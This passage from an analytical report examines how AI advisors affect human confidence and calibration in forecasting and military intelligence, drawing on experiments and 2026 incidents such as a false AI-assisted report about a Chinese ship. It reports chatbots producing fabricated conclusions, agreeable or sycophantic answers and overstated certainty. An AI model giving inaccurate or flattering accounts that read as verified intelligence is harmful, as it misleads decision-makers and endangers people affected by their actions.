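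A question about the computing power of the bitcoin network distorted this comparison. Many participants seem to have confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin and entered numbers that were far too low. People with the overconfident assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. But Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the question only after seeing the results, so the superforecasting assistant's advantage needs to be confirmed.

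Surprisingly, the overconfident assistant helped even though its figure for Mediterranean arrivals, when the researchers asked it directly for forecasts, was nearly six times the true number. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing the questions with a capable model may itself have helped. A simpler possibility is that most people have little idea how many commercial flights operate on a given day, so even a poor estimate would help them avoid the wildest guesses. Officials who know their subject would benefit less from such an estimate.

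The group medians are more worrying for an institution that pools its analysts' forecasts. Excluding the bitcoin question, people with the overconfident assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast was nearly twice as far from the truth. Taking a median largely cancels out mistakes in different directions, but not a bias that everyone takes from the same advisor.

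The experiment did not measure anyone's confidence. Participants gave a single number for each question, with no range or probability, so the overconfident assistant could have made them both more accurate and too sure of themselves. There was also no group without AI. This is an early result from a model that had no internet access, and it is better evidence that AI can improve forecasts than that it can correct overconfidence.

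### Checking a guess against the AI

A pilot study with live prediction-market questions came closer to measuring overconfidence, because participants gave probabilities. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), people in Berkeley, California, forecast events in economics, international relations and business. They discussed the questions in teams of three, but each made their own forecasts. Some teams could use one of four language models.

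| How people made their forecasts | Number of people | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The models alone averaged 0.055 and the market price scored 0.035 (lower is better). The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without it.

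The nine who used AI to check a guess scored worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by answering 50% to every question. Any set of forecasts that scores worse than that is too extreme and would improve if every probability moved halfway to 50%. Ming's notes on how they worked suggest that they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it.

The study can't show that their way of using AI caused the bad forecasts, because Ming grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, and the nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong. The groups are tiny, and Ming presents the results as preliminary. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an analyst who "checked it with the AI" has tested her judgment.

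### Whether confidence falls in the right places

In the experiment with faces, people changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly certain of. Kovach and colleagues found this pattern whether the AI was right or wrong, and whether or not participants had been told how accurate it was. Confidence therefore fell when the AI disagreed, which corrects overconfidence only if the person is usually the one who is wrong.

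Evidence from a wider range of tasks suggests that this is often true. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with people's own answers in about a third of cases.

The paper's averages imply that people's own answers were right about 85% of the time when the AI agreed with them and 38% of the time when it disagreed, so disagreement was a strong reason for people to doubt their answers. But when the AI disagreed and was right, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. They kept their own answers in about 71% of all disagreements.

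An experiment with fact-checkers adds to the evidence that overconfidence causes this resistance. Participants failed to use AI advice well mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, and partly because they underrated the AI. A researcher described the experiment in an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) directly measured how a language model's answers affect people's calibration. Participants answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and rated their confidence, then revised both after seeing the model's answer, in some cases with its stated confidence. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, runs against the hope that an AI answer will by itself bring confidence into line.

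### Letting disagreement trigger a review

An institution can use disagreement between a person and an AI without asking that person to judge the AI's advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the two decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

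On existing answers from six data sets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, this procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. In *Beyond AI advice*, it also did better on all ten data sets than the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. The average gain was about 4.5 points.

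The advantage of having a second person break ties came from the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. They disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People who saw the AI's advice and decided for themselves would be right in about 17 or 18 of the 34, and the tiebreaker in about 21. The tiebreaker therefore kept a human in charge of the decision but was no more accurate than always accepting the AI's answer.

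The procedure did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, because tiebreakers often made the same mistake as the AI. They rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who started with the right answer and then saw the AI's advice. For a decision such as a military strike, where a false positive could be disastrous, the procedure's greater overall accuracy may not make up for this weakness.

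A tiebreaker also doesn't make a disputed judgment safe to act on. If 21 of 34 disputed answers are right after review, the institution should be about 62% confident in them, far below an 85% threshold. An agency that recorded only the final answers couldn't tell which ones had been disputed. These results come from recombining past answers, so they don't show how people would behave if they knew that an AI or a colleague might overrule them.

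### Why a combined forecast can beat both

Suppose an analyst gives a ceasefire a 90% chance and a trade agreement a 50% chance, while an AI advisor gives them 50% and 90%. Both events happen, so each forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.13. Averaging the forecasts gives 70% for both events and a score of 0.09, better than either alone. If the AI had given the same forecasts as the analyst, averaging would have changed nothing.

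The gain depends on the two making different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 forecasting questions. If three equally accurate forecasters have errors that average zero, averaging their forecasts cuts the expected squared error by two thirds when the errors are uncorrelated, but by only about 15% when the correlation is 0.77.

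That correlation does not prove that the models share a bias. Spiro subtracted the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, from each forecast, so a surprising event gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. But averaging can't remove that kind of error either. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that the best combinations consisted of accurate models whose forecasts differed. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its predictions were less similar to the others.

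People and models also tend to err in the same direction. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found positive correlations between human and GPT-5 errors, both on ForecastBench and in predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They also worked out when someone who doesn't know how good an AI is can be sure of gaining from it. If the AI's errors tend to offset hers, its forecasts need only be somewhat informative. If they tend to make the same errors, the AI has to be better, or she has to be worse, before she can safely give it any weight.

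Formulas that combine human and AI forecasts have had mixed results. Alur and colleagues tested one on actively traded prediction markets. The market price alone was more accurate than their AI system, but a formula that gave the AI about a third of the weight beat both. On ForecastBench questions, where the AI was more accurate than the price, adding the price did not help.

In *ForecastGym* (2026), combining the market price with four models' average forecast was slightly less accurate than using the market price alone, even when the models got only 20% of the weight (a Brier score of 0.179 versus 0.176). The models' average alone scored 0.219, so they may have been too far behind the market to add anything. Results can also vary by subject. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used prediction markets to forecast whether published findings would hold up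 when repeated. Markets that mixed people and AI were the most accurate in sociology and political science, but markets of people alone did best in psychology.

Skilled people can achieve some of this gain themselves. Before language models were in wide use, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues ran an eight-month forecasting competition with 398 questions, described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023). They randomly assigned some forecasters to see only historical data and others to see a statistical model's predictions as well. Among skilled forecasters, those who saw the predictions were more accurate. Including machine forecasts when pooling everyone's answers also improved accuracy.

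Language models are not necessarily better than people at taking advice. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. An institution that wants the benefit of both should therefore record the two forecasts separately before any person or model tries to reconcile them.

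### AI as a critic

An AI can also argue against a judgment without making its own forecast. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a language model as a devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior participant said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But participants described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and some juniors doubted it was worth the effort.

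Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a "Socratic" model that asked questions and withheld answers. Thirty percent of them reasoned back and forth with the AI, compared with 21% in the main study. But people who would otherwise have copied the AI's answer scored 0.149, no better than those working without AI, and participants rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10. The Socratic model was a version of the weakest model in the study, so a stronger one might have done better.

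Telling a model to disagree does not guarantee that it will add anything useful. Byun and Wilder instructed GPT-5 models to look for factors that others might have missed. In the social science experiments, this changed the correlation between human and AI errors from 0.22 to −0.34. Combining the human and AI forecasts then reduced error by about 6% compared with the human forecasts alone, up from about 3% without the instruction. On ForecastBench, the instruction barely improved the combined forecasts.

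An AI critic may itself be overconfident. According to *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), language models in debates put their chance of winning at about 73% on average. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%. An official who trusted such a critic's certainty could abandon a sound judgment.

There is much less evidence for AI critics than enthusiasm for them. The "Chief Skeptic" described in Small Wars Journal in April 2026 is only a proposal, and none of the experiments with critics measured whether analysts' confidence moved closer to their actual accuracy. A critic that always attacks the leading view would also make the underconfident Canadian analysts even less confident, so a critic would need to argue for more certainty as readily as for less.

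### When the advice is unwelcome

Most of these experiments showed people the AI's advice or required them to consult it, but officials can choose when to ask and which answers to mention. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the US and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, a goal his own movement was spending money and energy on, and got answers of 1% and 2.2%. He admits that he rejected the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his worldview.

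His reason was that the question was unusual and long-term, unlike those on which the systems had proved reliable. That may be right, but anyone can say the same about a forecast they dislike. The objection is more credible from someone who decided which kinds of question to trust the AI on before seeing its answer.

An official who wants support for a decision can also keep asking, since a language model's forecast varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose an advisor puts the chance of a successful operation above 85% in only one attempt out of five. If the official asks five times, there is a 67% chance that at least one answer will be above 85%. If she reports only that answer, her colleagues will think that an independent forecast supports her, even though most of the advisor's answers did not.

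## What happens to confidence between the analyst and the decision-maker

Officials who repeat only the AI answers they like can make a weak case look strong. A judgment can also come to seem more certain as it moves up an institution, without anyone intending it. Staff cut caveats when they shorten reports, and offices that use the same AI model can seem to confirm one another's work. Deadlines leave less time for review, and leaders favour advice that matches their views. Review and dissent lower confidence, sometimes too much.

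### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to the report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that US forces had prepared to intercept the ship because of it.

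Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how CNN's sources think the error happened. A Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to help write up this conclusion in the military's usual format for intelligence.

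CNN had four sources, according to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military planes were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report just before the planned operation and found the mistake. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, says commanders had treated the report as accurate. Schuler suggests that its familiar format made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Readers usually have good reason to trust that format. Suppose an agency's reviewers receive 100 draft claims, 70 of them right, and remove 24 of the 30 wrong claims and none of the right ones. Of the 76 claims that reach readers, 92% are right, so readers who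 are 92% sure of them are well calibrated. If an analyst uses AI to put 100 unreviewed claims into the same format, only 70% are right, but readers have no reason to be less sure. Even though nobody has exaggerated anything, these readers are overconfident by 22 percentage points.

Much about the case is unknown. All the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI and how officials found the error. Schuler describes the main steps, but not what the analyst asked, whether the chatbot expressed doubt, or what the analyst checked.

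The Maritime Executive describes the chatbot as having made up its conclusion. An ambiguous manifest entry or a mistaken intercept could also have caused the error. Better calibration might have helped if the chatbot was guessing, but would have helped less if the classified data were wrong.

Nobody has published how sure the commanders were, either. They could recall the aircraft, so it made sense to send the aircraft with less certainty than boarding would require. The late discovery was part of a sound procedure if they always intended to check the intelligence before boarding, but it was luck if they would have boarded on the report alone.

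The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. Without knowing how many AI-assisted reports were correct, nobody can calculate an error rate or compare it with that of analysts working without AI. The case is still strong evidence that an unverified AI claim can reach armed forces as finished intelligence.

### How caveats drop out

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers were failing to brief colleagues on the uncertainty behind their data long before they had AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

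AI summaries can drop words such as "probably", but leaving out the condition an estimate depends on can do more damage. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts if its manifest is genuine, and a 10% chance if the manifest is forged. She thinks it is 60% likely to be genuine, so her overall estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%. If a summary gives the 90% without saying that it assumes a genuine manifest, readers will be 32 percentage points too confident, even though the summary copied the number correctly.

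Each rewrite is another chance to lose the condition. If every rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping it, it survives four rewrites only 66% of the time. The analyst could restore the condition if she saw the final version, but a busy office may not send it to her.

Reviewers can also add too much caution. Suppose a decision-maker will act if the chance of an attack is at least 85%, and an analyst correctly puts it at 90%. If three managers in turn each take off five points to be safe, the decision-maker reads 75% and does not act. Something similar may have happened to the Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied, which were underconfident after managers had reviewed them.

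### When several offices use the same model

Decision-makers often become more confident when separate offices reach the same conclusion. Intelligence agencies have long had to watch for reports that seem independent but come from one informant. Decision-makers can likewise mistake the offices' conclusions for independent ones if several offices consult the same AI model without telling one another.

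Suppose one in ten of the ships that agencies investigate carries weapons parts. An AI model flags 80% of the ships that carry them and 10% of those that don't. When it flags a ship, the odds that the ship carries weapons parts rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%, because the model is eight times as likely to flag a ship that carries them as one that doesn't.

If two more offices flag the ship using separate and equally reliable methods, each finding multiplies the odds by eight again, bringing them to 512 to 9, a probability of 98%. But if all three offices gave the same model the same documents and got the same answer, the second and third findings add no evidence, and the probability stays at 47%. A commander who counts the three findings as independent will still believe it is 98%.

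Offices that share a model may also give it different documents or check some things themselves. The table shows how much evidence their agreement provides if they all adopt the same answer from the model in some cases and reach independent conclusions in the rest.

| Offices that flagged the ship | Chance that it carries weapons parts |
|---|---|
| One | 47% |
| Three, always sharing an answer | 47% |
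| Three, sharing an answer half the time | 59% |
| Three, sharing an answer one time in ten | 85% |
| Three, always independent | 98% |

Even occasional sharing of answers makes it much more likely that every office will make the same mistake. Three independent offices would all flag an innocent ship once in 1,000 cases. If they share an answer one time in ten, this happens about 11 times in 1,000.

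Using different companies' models only partly solves the problem, because different models tend to make large errors on the same questions. A chatbot can also treat an earlier false report as evidence. If a second office's chatbot had searched military files and found the report on the Chinese ship, it could have cited that report as confirmation. None of the published accounts mentions this happening, or any other office confirming the cargo.

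According to Schuler, organisations across the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the output. The variety should make identical mistakes less common, but without a standard, any mistake is harder to catch. Targeting is more centralised. The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and suggests targets, supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

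A dissenting office can break a false consensus, but only if it examines evidence the others did not. In the example above, a commander would learn more from a photograph of the cargo than from a fourth answer from the same model.

### Whether groups weaken or strengthen a bias

A group can make a bias weaker or stronger, depending on how many of its members share it. Suppose five officials independently judge whether a rival is preparing an attack, then decide by majority vote. If each has a 40% chance of mistaking an exercise for an attack, the majority makes that mistake 32% of the time, but if each has a 60% chance, the majority makes it 68% of the time.

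Discussion among equals helped both the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project and the executives who predicted Nvidia's share price, but junior officials may be less willing to contradict a minister.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) considers how AI could affect groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts to reach agreement. HSDL's summary of the paper, *AI's Role in National Security Crisis Decisionmaking*, lists encouraging groupthink among the possible effects. This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result.

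Part of the effect could arise without any pressure to agree. Suppose five officials put the chance of an attack at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Each then sees an AI forecast of 90% and moves a third of the way toward it, as people typically do with advice. Their average rises from 70% to about 77%, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 40 points to about 27. If the minister takes the closer agreement as a further reason for confidence, she counts the AI's forecast twice.

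If the AI's forecast came from evidence the officials lacked, moving toward it could make them more accurate. But if the AI is biased, the group's median forecast can get worse even as individual members' forecasts improve. This happened across five of the six questions in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment with an overconfident chatbot.

### Deadlines and the time for review

A deadline can leave a decision-maker as confident as if the analysis had been carefully reviewed, even when it hasn't been. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is, on average, one target every 86 seconds or less. If a careful check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or a full day of nonstop work for 21 people.

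Planners can review fixed sites in advance, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long the checks took. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that US Central Command keeps target lists compiled over decades, which military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's more immediate worry is whether reviewers can keep up as AI compiles targets faster.

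People can approve an AI's recommendations hurriedly without being overconfident. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified bombing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. An officer who was 90% sure of each target could have been well calibrated. The objection to approving the strike would then be that 90% confidence is too low when civilians could be killed.

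AI could also collect and analyse information faster, leaving officials more time to deliberate. HSDL notes that it may instead raise more questions than it answers, because it produces so much material. That could make officials less certain, but it could also delay their decisions.

Whether officials slow down may depend on the role they think the AI has. Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, according to Virginia Commonwealth University. When AI had the authority to make decisions, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much more like people in a traditional crisis. Officials may therefore be less cautious with an AI advisor than with an AI that makes decisions itself, even if both rely on the same mistaken information.

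Speed can also make leaders overconfident about the war as a whole. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If an AI system identified 95% of its targets correctly, that would not mean the enemy had a 95% chance of surrendering.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), and Keating reports that most of the dead were children. Officials told The New York Times that US investigators had concluded the United States was responsible (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

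The targeting data were out of date. The US had classified the building as part of a naval facility, and the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 an analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times but did not update the database.

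Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered the intelligence and maintained the target lists. They think AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Klare reports that officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

Other accounts give AI a larger role. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on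 AI. The headline goes further than these findings, in which AI is only one of several causes.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus told a conference he believes a human made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. Both statements could be true even if Maven recommended the school. The software could have processed the data as designed, and an officer could have approved a target that came from an old list compiled by people.

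Minab is therefore weaker evidence that AI makes officials overconfident than the Chinese ship case is. CNN's sources traced the false claim about the ship to a chatbot, but the false classification at Minab was already in the database, and a human planner using the same data might have chosen the same building. The AI amplified overconfidence at Minab only if it made someone surer that the site was military or led reviewers to skip a check they would otherwise have made. Reviewers may have skipped a check, since Bloomberg's sources mention overreliance, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether anyone began the optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target.

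AI could have made such a mistake more likely somewhere in the campaign by increasing the number of strikes, without changing anyone's calibration. If 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong, an officer who is 99% sure of each target is well calibrated, but a force that strikes 100 of them can expect one mistake, and a force that strikes 1,000 can expect ten.

Keating reports that since the strike, Palantir has upgraded Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Such checks could prevent a similar error if they bring in new information. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any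 anomalies to a person. But approval from a second check that relied on the same outdated imagery would make officers more confident without giving them new evidence.

### Leaders and agreeable advice

Even if a judgment reaches the leader with its caveats intact, the leader may rely on it too much or too little. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". For example, if a president describes the enemy as weak when asking an AI advisor to assess a plan, the answer may start from that description. The president would then be wrong to treat the answer as independent evidence that the enemy is weak.

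The sycophancy experiments only partly support this argument, because the clearest distortions came from models that researchers had instructed to be agreeable, and none of the experiments tested heads of government. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) predicts a crisis of overconfidence in nuclear strategy as AI enters the field, but this is also a forecast.

Leaders can get the same false reassurance from people. Suppose ten advisors judge independently whether an invasion will succeed, and each is right 70% of the time. Three expect success and seven expect failure. If success and failure seemed equally likely beforehand, the ten opinions together imply only a 3% chance of success. But if the leader hears only from the three who agree with him, and assumes they are a representative sample, he will put the chance at 93%.

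An AI advisor could reduce that danger because it has no career to protect and can argue that a plan will fail whenever the leader asks it to. But the leader can also keep asking it in private until he gets an answer he likes. Human advisors may notice him doing this, and an intelligence agency can put its dissent in writing.

Some leaders may consult AI without an analyst in between. Vaswani reports in *AI can analyze a crisis. It can't broker peace* that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built himself a diplomatic "second brain" with open-source software. A minister who reads an AI's full answer sees the caveats that successive summaries can drop, but he also loses the colleagues who might have challenged the answer. Officials caught the mistake about the Chinese ship because they had a written report to examine. If a commander had asked the chatbot himself, there might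 have been no report to check.

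## Interface designs that change how people use AI advice

An official who consults an AI advisor directly has no analyst or reviewer to catch its mistakes, so much depends on what the screen shows her and when. Designers can add a confidence score, an explanation or a range to the AI's answer, withhold the answer until she has given her own, or let the advisor decline to answer. Many tests of these designs measured only how much people trusted or followed the AI. People can come to trust an AI more or less without becoming more accurate or better calibrated, so a change in trust alone is a poor reason to adopt a design.

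### Confidence scores

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when an AI's displayed probabilities are well calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated each application before and after seeing the AI's estimate of whether the borrower would repay. After each case, participants learned the outcome and rated their trust in the system.

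Recalibration cut the average difference between the rain model's probabilities and actual frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, and the loan model's from 6.4 to 0.6. It made no significant difference to trust or to the correlation between the forecasts and people's actions. Participants could recognise a useless system, since they gave their lowest trust ratings to a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes. But 20 cases are too few to reveal an error of nine points.

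These results are weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter. Only 30 or 35 people saw each version, and a correlation can stay the same despite an important change. For example, it wouldn't change if every forecast fell by ten points and everyone became correspondingly less willing to act. In the earlier experiment with city photographs, people's accuracy improved more with a well-calibrated AI than with one that was overconfident by ten points.

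Nizri and colleagues got people's actions to follow forecasts more closely by deliberately displaying more extreme probabilities, though people's trust did not change. They relied on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. Their formula therefore turns a calibrated 82% into about 96%. But an official who takes the 96% literally will be 14 points too confident, and so will any minister she repeats it to.

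A confidence display can also affect judgments people make without the AI. In the income-guessing experiment by Li and colleagues, participants answered 40 more questions alone after working with the AI. Their confidence remained closer to the AI's than it had been at the start, although their accuracy had not changed. The effect did not clearly persist among those who learned after each question whether they had been right.

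Wording that signals doubt has a similar weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but did not make them more accurate. Like any general warning, such wording helps only people who are overconfident. Hedging also does not always reduce trust, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased it.

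### Explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 people were given visual puzzles in which they had to complete a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

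| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but not more confident. Reading the explanation then made them slightly more confident without improving their accuracy, though they might have become surer simply by considering the same puzzle a third time. Still, participants who had seen only the answer were, if anything, better calibrated than those who had also seen the explanation.

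Explanations were much more useful on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people to four kinds of support from an AI that was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5% right, more than the AI itself. When the AI was wrong, people with its explanations still answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without them. Showing the AI's probability for each option did not significantly improve on showing its answer alone, on either the LSAT questions or the puzzles.

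The most likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check a verbal argument step by step, but can't easily check a description of a visual pattern without solving the puzzle. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Only part of a forecast is easy to check. An official can quickly check whether a militia has signed a ceasefire, but not whether its refusal makes a collapse 20% or 40% likely.

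Koch describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations increased confidence in a language model's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, people were about equally confident with and without explanations. The AI's stated certainty had more effect, with confidence averaging 5.9 out of 7 when the AI expressed certainty and 5.6 when it did not.

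An explanation's content may matter more than its length. In the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, experienced players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's words, though these features were poor predictors of whether the AI was right.

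### Answering before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with simple explanations in an experiment with 199 people. One design showed the AI's advice only on request, another made people wait for it, and the third made them answer first. Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI, though they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

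According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice, so people using them did not do significantly better than people without AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* cites a later test with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would be violent.

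Making people ask for AI advice may do little to protect them. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could choose to consult the AI said "I don't know" almost as rarely as those who saw its answers automatically.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the answer-first design with a language model. They assigned 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases either to use a version of GPT-4 from the start or to answer first and then consult it. The model listed where its own assessment agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised both.

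| | Score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, without AI | 75% | Not reported |
| Final answers, physician first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Final answers, AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The two AI groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but the physicians who saw the AI's view first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering before seeing the AI's view therefore brought no gain in accuracy to offset any extra time. An extra minute hardly matters for a ceasefire forecast, but an extra minute per target would add about 17 hours to a review of 1,000 targets.

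At least 95% of physicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, and nearly all said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues did not compare that confidence with accuracy, so the trial cannot show whether either order reduced overconfidence.

Having users commit to an answer first can also bias the AI. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but gave it both together. In a sample of 29 cases, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a physician's answers. An official who enters her estimate and then reads the AI's may therefore mistake a repetition of her own view for independent support. The system can prevent this by completing its forecast before it receives hers.

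People may also become attached to an answer once they have given it. The quiz teams always answered before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. Because every team answered first, the results don't show how much of this came from committing to an answer and how much from an AI agreeing with it.

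### Ranges and sets of possible answers

An advisor can list several possible answers instead of only the most likely one. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many to list. The designer takes past cases with known answers and finds the probability cutoff that would have kept the right answer on the list in, say, 90% of them. For each new case, the system lists every answer with a probability above that cutoff.

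Suppose an AI is judging who carried out a cyberattack, and the screen lists every suspect whose probability is above a 10% cutoff. If the AI gives four suspects probabilities of 55%, 30%, 12% and 3%, the screen lists the first three. If it gives one suspect 92%, the screen lists only that one. A system that showed only the top suspect would make the two cases look equally clear.

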